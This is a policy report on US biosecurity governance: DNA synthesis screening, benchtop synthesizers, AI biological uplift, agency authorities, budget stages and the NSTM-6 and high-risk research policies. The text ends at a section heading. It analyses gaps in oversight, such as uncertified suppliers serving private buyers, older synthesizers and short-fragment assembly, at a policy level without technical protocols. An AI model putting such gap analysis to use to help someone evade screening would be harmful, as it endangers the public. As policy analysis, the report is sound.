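# Biosecurity governance gaps in the United States: AI-enabled biological risk and the biodefense budget

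## The technologies, agencies and budget terms involved

Biosecurity is the effort to keep dangerous organisms and toxins, and the means of making them, away from people who would misuse them. Biodefense is the wider work of detecting, treating and recovering from outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Many US federal agencies do part of this work, but none is responsible for all of it. *Transforming American Biosecurity*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes a single new agency and quotes the sponsors of a Senate bill introduced in January 2026, who wrote that biosecurity authorities are "spread among multiple agencies".

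US biosecurity governance grew in response to emergencies. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the laws that still govern who may hold dangerous pathogens. Covid-19 prompted the most recent round of federal planning. *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025) reports that the disease killed more than 7 million people worldwide and 1.2 million in the United States.

### Synthetic DNA and the machines that make it

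Researchers once had to extract a gene from an organism before they could work with it. Today they can copy a sequence from a public database, or write a new one, and send the file to a company that builds matching strands of DNA or RNA. The company can also assemble these strands into working genes or even entire genomes (Berman, 2026, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*). The customer receives the physical material without handling the organism the sequence came from.

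Short single strands, called oligonucleotides, are everyday laboratory supplies. Gene-length DNA is harder to make because it needs a low error rate and careful quality control, so fewer firms sell it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), counts roughly 200 gene-length suppliers worldwide, with 33 percent in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. The US share of worldwide purchases is higher, at 30 to 40 percent, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Drug companies, universities and contract research firms make most of those US purchases.

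The security worry took its present form in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material. Virologists were not much surprised. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that other researchers had produced the virus from cloned DNA some twenty years earlier. The policy debate shifted because the Stony Brook team needed no live virus, only sequence data and commercially available products. IFP reports that the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 to synthesize then and that the equivalent material would now cost less than $1,000. These prices cover only the DNA, not the laboratory or the skill needed to make virus from it.

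Synthesis screening is the main safeguard at this point. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with known sequences of concern (genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) and checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. IFP compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other places where a government might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and rated it the most promising. Unlike an order for pipettes, an order for DNA shows what the buyer wants to make. Epstein and colleagues report that skeptics see buying DNA as only the start of a complicated process and point to other ways of getting a pathogen. Screening may be the best single checkpoint and still miss anyone who obtains a pathogen without ordering DNA.

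A benchtop synthesizer moves manufacturing into the user's own laboratory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warned that these machines could disrupt the centralized market and the safety practices that depend on it (NTI 2023). A company filling an ordinary order sees the sequence before it ships anything, but nobody outside the laboratory sees a sequence made on a benchtop machine unless the manufacturer builds the machine to send each job out for approval. Controls therefore have to apply to the machine's sale, its software, or both. As of June 2026, IFP could find no one anywhere working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

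### AI models and biological uplift

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It takes instructions in ordinary language and replies in text or, working as an agent, carries out tasks on a computer. A biological AI model learns from biological data such as genomes and proteins, and designs or predicts biological sequences. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the research organization RAND, distinguishes the two by their output, since chatbots produce text and some biological tools produce DNA and RNA sequences.

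Frontier models and biological models present different risks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former senior officials, says in its brief *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen, while biological design tools can create new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. A frontier model can advise on a wide range of subjects, whereas a biological model is more specialized and its user has to know what to ask for and what to do with the result. This distinction is weakening because an agent built on a frontier model can operate a biological model for its user.

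AI models for biology have advanced quickly. In April 2025 the National Academy of Sciences judged that existing tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. Five months later researchers published the first viable AI-generated genomes, for viruses that infect bacteria, not people. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a program to detect AI-enabled pathogens, cites both events and adds that the new genomes are still similar enough to a natural virus for existing screening methods to recognize them. IFP instead emphasizes that some of the viruses differ enough from known ones to count as a new species. The result is an advance in design, but it does not yet show that AI can produce a genome that screening methods cannot recognize.

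Biological uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do harmful biological work from using an AI system, compared with using only other resources such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook provides no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if the answer looks alarming. An estimate of uplift therefore depends on who the person is and which alternative the evaluator chooses as the baseline.

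A novice faces basic obstacles in choosing a workable approach, understanding the literature and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Some of this is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down, and how much of it a model can supply is still debated. A trained scientist already has that skill, but AI might help them work faster or produce a design that nobody could have produced before. IFP expects that as models improve, more people will be able to carry out an attack and the range of possible threats will widen. These two effects call for different defenses. Customer checks bear most directly on a larger pool of attackers, while new designs put more strain on screening software that works from a list of known dangers.

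Uplift refers to ability and leaves out motive. After a workshop, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) concluded that there is no good explanation for the near-total absence of biological attacks by armies and terrorists, since the technical barriers seem low. If something other than difficulty has held attackers back, making the work easier may raise the danger by less than the capability figures suggest. Nobody knows what that other factor is, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

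### The federal bodies and their powers

The Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy* put the number of federal agencies involved at more than 20. The table covers those that matter most to the disputes over screening, AI testing and spending. ASPR, BARDA, the CDC and the NIH are all part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

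| Body | Role | Main legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Sets policy across agencies; issued the 2026 screening policy, NSTM-6 | Executive orders, which a later president can revoke |
| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) | Prepares for and responds to health emergencies | Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 |
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) | Pays for late-stage development of vaccines, drugs and diagnostics | The same 2006 act, and the Project BioShield Act of 2004 |
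| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Tracks disease; regulates pathogens dangerous to people | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Funds biomedical research and sets safety conditions for it | Terms of its grants |
| Commerce: National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Writes screening standards and tests screening software | NSTM-6; no general power to regulate sellers |
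| Commerce: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST | Tests AI models | Agreements with developers |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security | Licenses exports of listed pathogens, genetic material and equipment | Export Administration Regulations |
| Homeland Security | Inspects goods at the border; determines which agents are material threats | Homeland Security Act of 2002; Project BioShield Act |
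| Defense | Develops medical protection for troops; gathers medical intelligence | Annual defense authorization and spending laws |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates biological crimes; takes reports of suspicious DNA orders | Federal criminal law on biological weapons |
| Agriculture | Regulates pathogens dangerous to animals and plants | Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002 |

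Several of these powers seem to fall short of what the job requires. By statute, BARDA can use Project BioShield's reserve fund only for agents that the government has formally determined to be material threats. That rule fits poorly with a pathogen nobody has seen before, and rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* asks Congress to lift it. Border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The Defense Department does not fully know its own biodefense capabilities and gaps, according to ExecutiveGov's report on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

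GAO has repeatedly reported that the fragmentation of biodefense causes problems with leadership and collaboration, and since 2022 it has kept HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its High Risk List, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). The White House is the natural place to coordinate departments, but CGSR notes that its central biosecurity function has stood down. Two bills in Congress from September 2026 would add to this fragmentation by giving Homeland Security new duties to protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*.

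### What existing law reaches and what it leaves out

The strictest federal controls are the select agent rules, which rest on the two 2002 statutes in the table. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture maintain a list of pathogens and toxins, and nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without registering. The rules also cover synthetic nucleic acids that can directly produce an infectious listed virus or that encode the functional form of a listed toxin, but little other synthetic material. According to Berman, the rules' main limitation is that they focus on whole genomes, which leaves out other sequences of concern.

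Congress went further for smallpox with a 2004 law that makes it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesize the virus without authorization, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defines the virus to include anything containing at least 85 percent of its gene sequence. DNA manufacturers feared that this definition also covered the harmless relative that doctors use as smallpox vaccine. Epstein and colleagues recount that a federal advisory board recommended repeal two years later for that reason. Anyone drafting a new screening law faces the same difficulty, because a legal definition of a dangerous sequence can easily cover too much or too little.

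Export controls apply when material leaves the country, so they do not cover an ordinary sale from one American company to another. Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department to send listed pathogens and their genetic material to many destinations, and the controls also cover benchtop synthesizers. Berman reads the rules on genetic material as covering only whole genomes. Epstein and colleagues read them as also covering genes from listed agents that could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". Theirs is the better reading because the quoted words come from the controls themselves. Exporters do not need a license to ship listed agents to other members of the Australia Group, 42 countries that align their export rules.

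These rules do not require suppliers to screen orders. They do give a careful firm a strong reason to check, because shipping a controlled sequence to an unauthorized customer is illegal, and Berman even describes screening as effectively required. But a supplier that does not screen breaks these rules only if it makes such a shipment, and the rules do not restrict shipments of sequences that no list covers.

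Conditions on federal grants fill part of the gap. Since 1976 the NIH has set safety guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which call on research institutions to establish review committees. In July 2026 the White House added a policy on high-risk life sciences research. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that it treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. NSTM-6 also uses grant conditions to govern DNA purchases. Such conditions have limited reach. A person planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a grant, and an estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States takes place without federal funds, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of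 nucleic acid constructs*.

None of these rules covers AI models. The select agent rules govern materials and the people who hold them, and grant conditions govern funded research. Neither requires a company to find out what its model can do before releasing it.

### How to read a federal budget figure

Claims that the government has cut biodefense, or has not, often refer to different stages of one process. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends. Money for any program passes through up to five steps:

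1. **Request.** The president proposes spending to Congress. The request shows what an administration wants and has no legal force.
2. **Committee bills.** Appropriations committees in the House and the Senate write their own bills, which may ignore the request and often differ from each other. HHS, Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and Agriculture do not share a single bill, so Congress never votes on biodefense as a whole.
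3. **Enacted law.** Both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. This sets the enacted level, the usual baseline for comparison.
4. **Continuing resolution.** If the year begins without an enacted bill, Congress can pass a stopgap law, which generally holds programs at the previous year's rate and prevents new ones from starting.
5. **Actual spending.** Agencies sign contracts and award grants, and the Treasury pays the bills, sometimes years later. An agency can also delay awards or cancel them, and Congress can take money back by passing another law.

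Suppose a program received $100 million last year. The president requests $60 million for this year, a House committee approves $90 million, Congress passes a continuing resolution at $100 million, and the agency commits $70 million before the year closes. Officials can truthfully describe a 40 percent cut based on the request, a 10 percent cut based on the committee's figure, or no cut based on the continuing resolution, while the laboratories that depend on the program have lost 30 percent.

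The last step is the easiest to overlook, because comparing requests with enacted laws does not capture it. In March 2025 HHS acknowledged that it planned to reclaim $11.4 billion already issued to state and local health agencies and others for the Covid-19 response. That August its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would withdraw $500 million from a BARDA program to develop mRNA vaccines. Feller reports both actions, and also reports staffing figures that could mislead in a similar way. In October 2025 about 1,300 CDC employees received dismissal notices, and the agency withdrew 700 of the notices a day later.

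Advocates of higher spending often cite a professional judgment budget, which is an agency's own estimate of what its mission would cost without the limits of the president's request. This estimate is not one of the five steps. A gap between it and the enacted level measures unmet need as the agency sees it, and may exist even in a year when funding rose.

### Five positions on what Washington should do

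The Trump administration attaches screening rules to federal research money, which bind grant recipients and the companies that sell to them. Supporters of a universal law, including the scientists and former officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), want every supplier to screen every order, regardless of who funds it. Others want to require federal testing of AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. Advocates of stronger defenses want more money for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and a rebuilt White House staff to direct this work. CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, from a working group that set out to reverse the decline of the biodefense enterprise, proposes a similar program. Officials who favor cutting or redirecting the money argue that HHS can do more at lower cost and should prioritize chronic disease. According to a critical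 article in Infection Control Today (2026), the heads of the NIH and its infectious disease institute have described no longer treating biodefense and pandemic preparedness as a main focus.

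## The administration's approach: rules attached to federal research money

The Trump administration has built its biosecurity policy on the terms under which federal agencies fund research. The president controls those terms but has no general power to make a private company screen its customers. A laboratory that accepts a federal grant agrees to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers and to avoid certain dangerous experiments. If it breaks the agreement, it can lose the money.

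There is a good case for using grant conditions. They need no new law, and Congress has passed no general screening statute in the 24 years since the Stony Brook poliovirus experiment. Agencies can also rewrite a condition when the science changes, whereas only Congress could change the disputed definition of the virus in the 2004 smallpox law. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology well before today's AI models existed, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are "hard to modify in response to rapid technological change". It favored industry guidelines that the government reinforces through its own policies, and funding rules come close to that.

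The approach also imposes no new duties on a company that takes no federal research money and sells to nobody who does. The rules may still affect much of the market, because a supplier that wants university customers has to build a screening system, and screening every order is probably simpler than sorting customers by who funds their research. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that funding rules would "rapidly drive market adoption" if they applied to whole institutions and to all federal research funding that involves synthesis. Mehta and Hopkins see a similar effect abroad, where suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty.

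### From Executive Order 14110 to NSTM-6

President Biden introduced this approach in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, an order on AI with several biological provisions. The order required developers to report to the Commerce Department if they used more than 10^23 computing operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data. It also commissioned a study from the National Academies on how AI changes biological risk.

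The order's most lasting provision directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework that would encourage DNA suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, as quoted in *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. Agencies that fund the life sciences would then make the framework a condition of their grants. The White House said this would create "powerful incentives to ensure appropriate screening", according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. Most suppliers already screened orders at the time, so the provision was aimed mainly at those that did not.

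OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) six months later, on April 29, 2024. It covered federally funded purchases of DNA, RNA, whole genomes and benchtop synthesizers, including purchases for research abroad on American grants, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) for sequences of concern, but they could choose their own software. According to Rutgers's instructions to its researchers, suppliers also had to post a public statement that they complied, verify customers, report suspect orders, keep records for three years and protect their computer systems. These duties began on April 26, 2025.

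Trump had already revoked the order behind the framework, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty for AI developers. The framework was a separate document and remained in place. On May 5, nine days after the framework's main duties took effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research." It suspended federal funding for experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous until the government had written a new policy on them. It also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and called for enforcement terms, which the 2024 version lacked.

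The administration repeated the commitment in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan, as quoted by Nextgov, warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It recommended that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that the government enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' own statements. It also proposed a system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and asked CAISI to keep working with other agencies to test AI models for national security risks. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites the plan as evidence that the White House regards screening as a critical safeguard.

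OSTP then missed its August 2025 deadline by 15 months, and the White House issued NSTM-6 on November 5, 2026. The White House was also late with the policy on dangerous experiments, as Reason (2025) reported in September 2025. These delays weaken the claim that funding rules can change quickly. Quick change is possible, since the Biden White House went from order to framework in six months. The Trump White House took a year and a half to issue the replacement, although it didn't need a vote in Congress.

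### Whether the 2024 framework stayed in force

Accounts of those eighteen months contradict each other. Some writers say Executive Order 14292 rescinded the framework, while others say the framework was voluntary from the beginning. On October 2, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) treated it as law in force for DNA companies, with a stricter standard due on October 13.

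The framework probably remained a condition of federal funding until NSTM-6 replaced it. Executive Order 14292 told agencies to "revise or replace" the document, which suggests that the order itself did not abolish it. ASPR's web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, supports this reading because it announced a coming new version but still described the framework's requirements as a condition of receiving research money. Suppliers had reason to keep complying, and some made public statements about compliance, such as Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*.

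The framework required grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers had to follow it only if they wanted those customers, so it is partly right to call the framework voluntary. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance, so a dishonest or careless one was unlikely to be caught. The requirement's legal status is much clearer than how vigorously agencies enforced it while they waited for its replacement.

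The framework's requirements had become uncertain by October 2026. That month, as originally planned, it was due to shorten the screening window to 50 nucleotides and broaden the definition of a sequence of concern. Ram explains that suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble an entry on a government list. That is much harder for software, and the government had promised guidance before the deadline but had issued none with eleven days left. NSTM-6 then replaced the whole framework 23 days after the stricter standard took effect.

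### How NSTM-6 works

Under the new policy's central rule, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* is the source for this rule and for the details that follow, unless another source is cited.

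To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener (screening software or a screening service) that NIST has verified. NIST will write the standards and maintain both the list of sequences and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. It will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The supplier must also verify its customers and keep its records for at least eight years.

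When an order is flagged, the screener now notifies federal authorities such as the FBI directly, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve with the customer. Under the 2024 framework, the government relied on suppliers alone to report, and suppliers have a commercial reason to give customers the benefit of the doubt. NIST will set common procedures and timelines for these reports.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines but did not restrict what a laboratory could print after buying one. A machine sold under NSTM-6 must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Manufacturers may allow limited offline use, under conditions that NIST has verified.

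| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own public statement | Certification, with a screener that NIST has verified |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and screeners |
| Minimum record keeping | Three years | Eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Controls on sale | Controls on sale and on each job |
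| Penalties | No special penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act liability |

The penalties are the largest change. A recipient that violates the rules can immediately lose its current funding and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally rather than let each laboratory choose its own supplier.

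The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A falsehood counts only if it is "material", meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay, so the policy connects compliance to payment decisions. But the Supreme Court held in 2016, in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, that a requirement does not become material merely because the government labels it a condition of payment. Government lawyers would probably still need evidence that the agency cared about DNA purchasing when it paid the grant. Even so, university lawyers are likely to take the threat of a lawsuit by a disgruntled employee seriously.

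The rules take effect in phases and reach full force in October 2027. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*, gives the phase-in period as 340 days from publication.

### One order placed by two laboratories

Suppose that in late 2027 a university laboratory with an NIH grant wants a gene 1,200 nucleotides long. Its purchasing office must choose a certified supplier, which confirms the customer's identity and passes the sequence to its verified screener. If the screener finds nothing, the supplier makes the gene, ships it and keeps the record for eight years. If the screener flags the sequence, a report goes to the federal authorities while the supplier asks the laboratory what the gene is for. A laboratory with a good explanation and the right permits can presumably still get its gene. Ordering from an uncertified firm would put the laboratory's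 grant, and perhaps its university's funding, at risk.

A start-up funded entirely by investors may well buy the same gene from a certified supplier that screens everyone, in which case little changes. But it can also buy from a firm that has never applied for certification, and neither company would violate NSTM-6. The only federal instructions on screening that address this sale are recommendations. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* sets out HHS guidance that suppliers should verify customers who order sequences of concern, and that makers of benchtop machines should check sequences before printing them. A firm that ignores the guidance faces no penalty, though the select agent rules still apply to what it ships.

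Whether the rules cover a privately funded project at a university that also holds federal grants is less clear. *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the 2024 framework, describes a rule about purchases made with federal life sciences money. NTI describes NSTM-6 as a rule about the people and organizations that receive such money. If agencies apply it that way, a university could not use a foundation's grant to buy from an uncertified supplier, and the policy would cover much more than federally funded experiments. ARI had urged this whole-institution approach in 2025. It would still not cover a start-up that receives no federal life sciences money.

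### Objections, and the policy's answers

Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed NSTM-6 but also listed what it leaves out. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarizes Phie Jacobs's report in Science as saying that the policy "draws tempered praise from biosecurity experts". Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to Wang. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls the policy a big step toward their goal of having more than 80 percent of DNA and benchtop suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

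The policy's most important gap is that it does not cover private buyers, and Esvelt and NTI both object to this. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will respond to the policy by screening all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA. NTI is less hopeful about firms that sell only to private customers, because they would pay for screening without gaining access to new business. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this.

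This gap also weakens the argument that the approach spares private firms a burden. According to NTI, the administration acknowledges in the policy's preamble that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole domestic market. Many of the firms that the administration is sparing would apparently prefer a rule that also bound their competitors. The approach mainly benefits companies that do not screen. Some may be small firms for which the cost of screening is a real hardship, but they are also the firms that a malicious customer would look for.

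Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points to the benchtop synthesizers already in laboratories, which are not covered by the job-by-job controls because those apply only to new machines. Wang reports that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for old ones. An owner who wants to avoid screening has no reason to accept such an offer, so the older machines will remain a problem until they wear out.

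Esvelt also criticizes the 50-nucleotide threshold, because someone might assemble a dangerous sequence from pieces too short for the rule to cover. The policy does narrow this gap, since the threshold is a quarter of the length that applied until October 2026. But Monrad and colleagues report that gene-length screening is no longer a sufficient safeguard on its own, because newer methods can build genomes from short strands, and they are supporting work on screening shorter fragments. A lower threshold would catch more, but it would also cover the short strands that laboratories order every day and so increase the burden on ordinary research.

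NIST has to produce standards, a sequence list, a verification program and a testing program, all "subject to the availability of funding", as NTI notes. Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time for so much work, and Esvelt expects a heavy new load on the biosafety officers at research institutions. The only real provision for either problem is the phased schedule. The design depends on NIST, because a supplier cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one. If NIST is late, agencies will have to postpone the requirement or accept something weaker. The missing guidance of October 2026 suggests that delay is a practical worry.

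Gronvall's two broader complaints are that the policy has force only inside the United States and that people can modify organisms in many ways without ordering new DNA. The buying power that Mehta and Hopkins describe partly answers the first, since a foreign firm that wants grant-funded American customers will need certification. The second is correct, and no screening rule could resolve it. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

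The last weakness of this approach is that a later president can undo it. ARI warned in 2025 that "policy whiplash" between administrations could discourage companies from investing in screening systems. Events since then support the warning. Suppliers adapted to one framework, learned nine days after it took effect that the White House would replace it, and waited eighteen months to learn what the replacement would be. ARI recommended that Congress put the funding requirement into law but leave the technical details to agencies, which could update them without new legislation. That would keep most of the flexibility that makes grant conditions attractive.

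### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The administration also uses funding rules to control experiments. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which OSTP approved on July 20, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new kinds of hosts, when the result could seriously damage society. The policy also ends federal life sciences funding for research in countries of concern, or with foreign institutions and individuals on a government list.

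Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If a proposal only might meet it, a new independent review body examines the proposal before any agency can fund it, and aims to finish within 90 days. Each year, the body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal does not meet the definition. A scientist whose funded project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The penalties are the same as under NSTM-6: loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility, and possible liability under the False Claims Act.

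ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents this as one clear standard replacing several complex and subjective ones. Outside experts found it less clear. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on such work, said the ways it could be implemented "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026). Gronvall told Reardon that she thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally.

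An earlier episode partly supports their concern. In July 2025 the NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments under Executive Order 14292, before the detailed policy existed. Reason reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. The new policy again defines danger by likely outcomes rather than by a list of organisms. This should help it cover agents nobody has seen before, but it also leaves much to reviewers' judgment.

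The policy reaches somewhat further into privately funded work than a funding ban alone would. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and must report each year any privately funded projects that meet them. An institution with no federal money is only strongly encouraged to do the same, and is warned that not doing so may affect its eligibility for federal money later. The U.S. government concedes in a footnote that stopping such research at every American organization would take "additional statutory action". The administration therefore agrees with its critics about the limits of grant conditions, at least for experiments. It has assigned an interagency group to explore what to do about private research.

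Work done only on computers falls largely outside the policy. A federally funded team may develop a biological AI model and use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the project involves an entity of concern. The rules apply when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory and the work would meet the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes the boundary the same way. OSTP will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

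This exemption seems inconsistent with the policy's definition of serious harm to society, which includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself. A computer file describing a more dangerous pathogen would seem to qualify. There are still practical reasons to keep the exemption. The methods for designing a harmful protein overlap heavily with those for designing a drug, and the administration is promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, a program it launched in November 2025 to speed up science. The administration's two policies instead apply controls when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. A grant-funded team would face a review of the experiment and a check on the DNA order, but a company with no federal money could design the same agent, order the DNA from an uncertified supplier and face neither.

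## The case for a law covering every seller of synthetic DNA

Supporters of a universal law want Congress to close the gap that grant conditions leave by placing the duty to screen on the seller, whoever the buyer is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who designs a pathogen on a computer still needs physical DNA or RNA to build it.
2. A limited number of companies can make that material in useful lengths.
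3. Screening costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.
4. A company that screens bears costs and loses orders, so some of its competitors will choose not to.
5. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so the duty has to bind all of them.

### Turning a design into DNA

IFP makes the fullest case that an attacker needs a DNA supplier. Nearly every project to engineer a pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and nobody can make accurate gene-length DNA at home the way hobbyists mix their own growth medium for bacteria. Controls on most other laboratory inputs, by contrast, affect only one kind of threat. For instance, restricting a breed of mouse used to study one family of viruses does nothing about the other families.

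The number of DNA suppliers depends on the length of the strands. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, report that about four companies (IDT, Twist Bioscience, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk market, while dozens of smaller ones specialize in long or difficult sequences. IFP's figures imply that about 50 suppliers in the United States make gene-length DNA, which a modest inspection office should be able to handle, but up to five times as many manufacturers make short strands.

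### What screening costs

The usual estimate of costs and benefits comes from an analysis published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent. IFP puts the net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years. Hovde and colleagues expect a similar result in the United States, since few of the inputs are specific to Britain. But the estimate depends on a guess about how often synthetic DNA would lead to disaster without screening. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used it to build a biological weapon, so there are no past cases from which to calculate that rate. The ratio is favorable mainly because a pandemic is so expensive that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a lot.

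The costs are easier to estimate. Free software can compare an order with lists of known dangerous sequences, and IFP argues that no supplier can credibly call that step too expensive. Checking the customer takes more labor, because someone has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which this check cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at equal or better accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check would equal 7 to 20 percent of the price of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2 percent.

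These figures create a difficulty for the fourth step of the argument, because if screening is nearly free, a firm that screens should lose little business to one that doesn't. Part of the answer is that screening has costs beyond the check itself. Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. A competitor that skips the check can take those orders. A cost that is trivial to society can also determine which of two firms sells a $70 gene.

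The firm also gets little in return for what it spends on screening. The public receives nearly all the benefit, and a careless supplier risks little because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker without good order records. IFP expects cheaper customer checks to persuade more companies to screen, but thinks some never will because screening brings them no advantage. That seems right, so there would still be a case for a mandate even if the competitive disadvantage shrank.

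### Why partial coverage falls short

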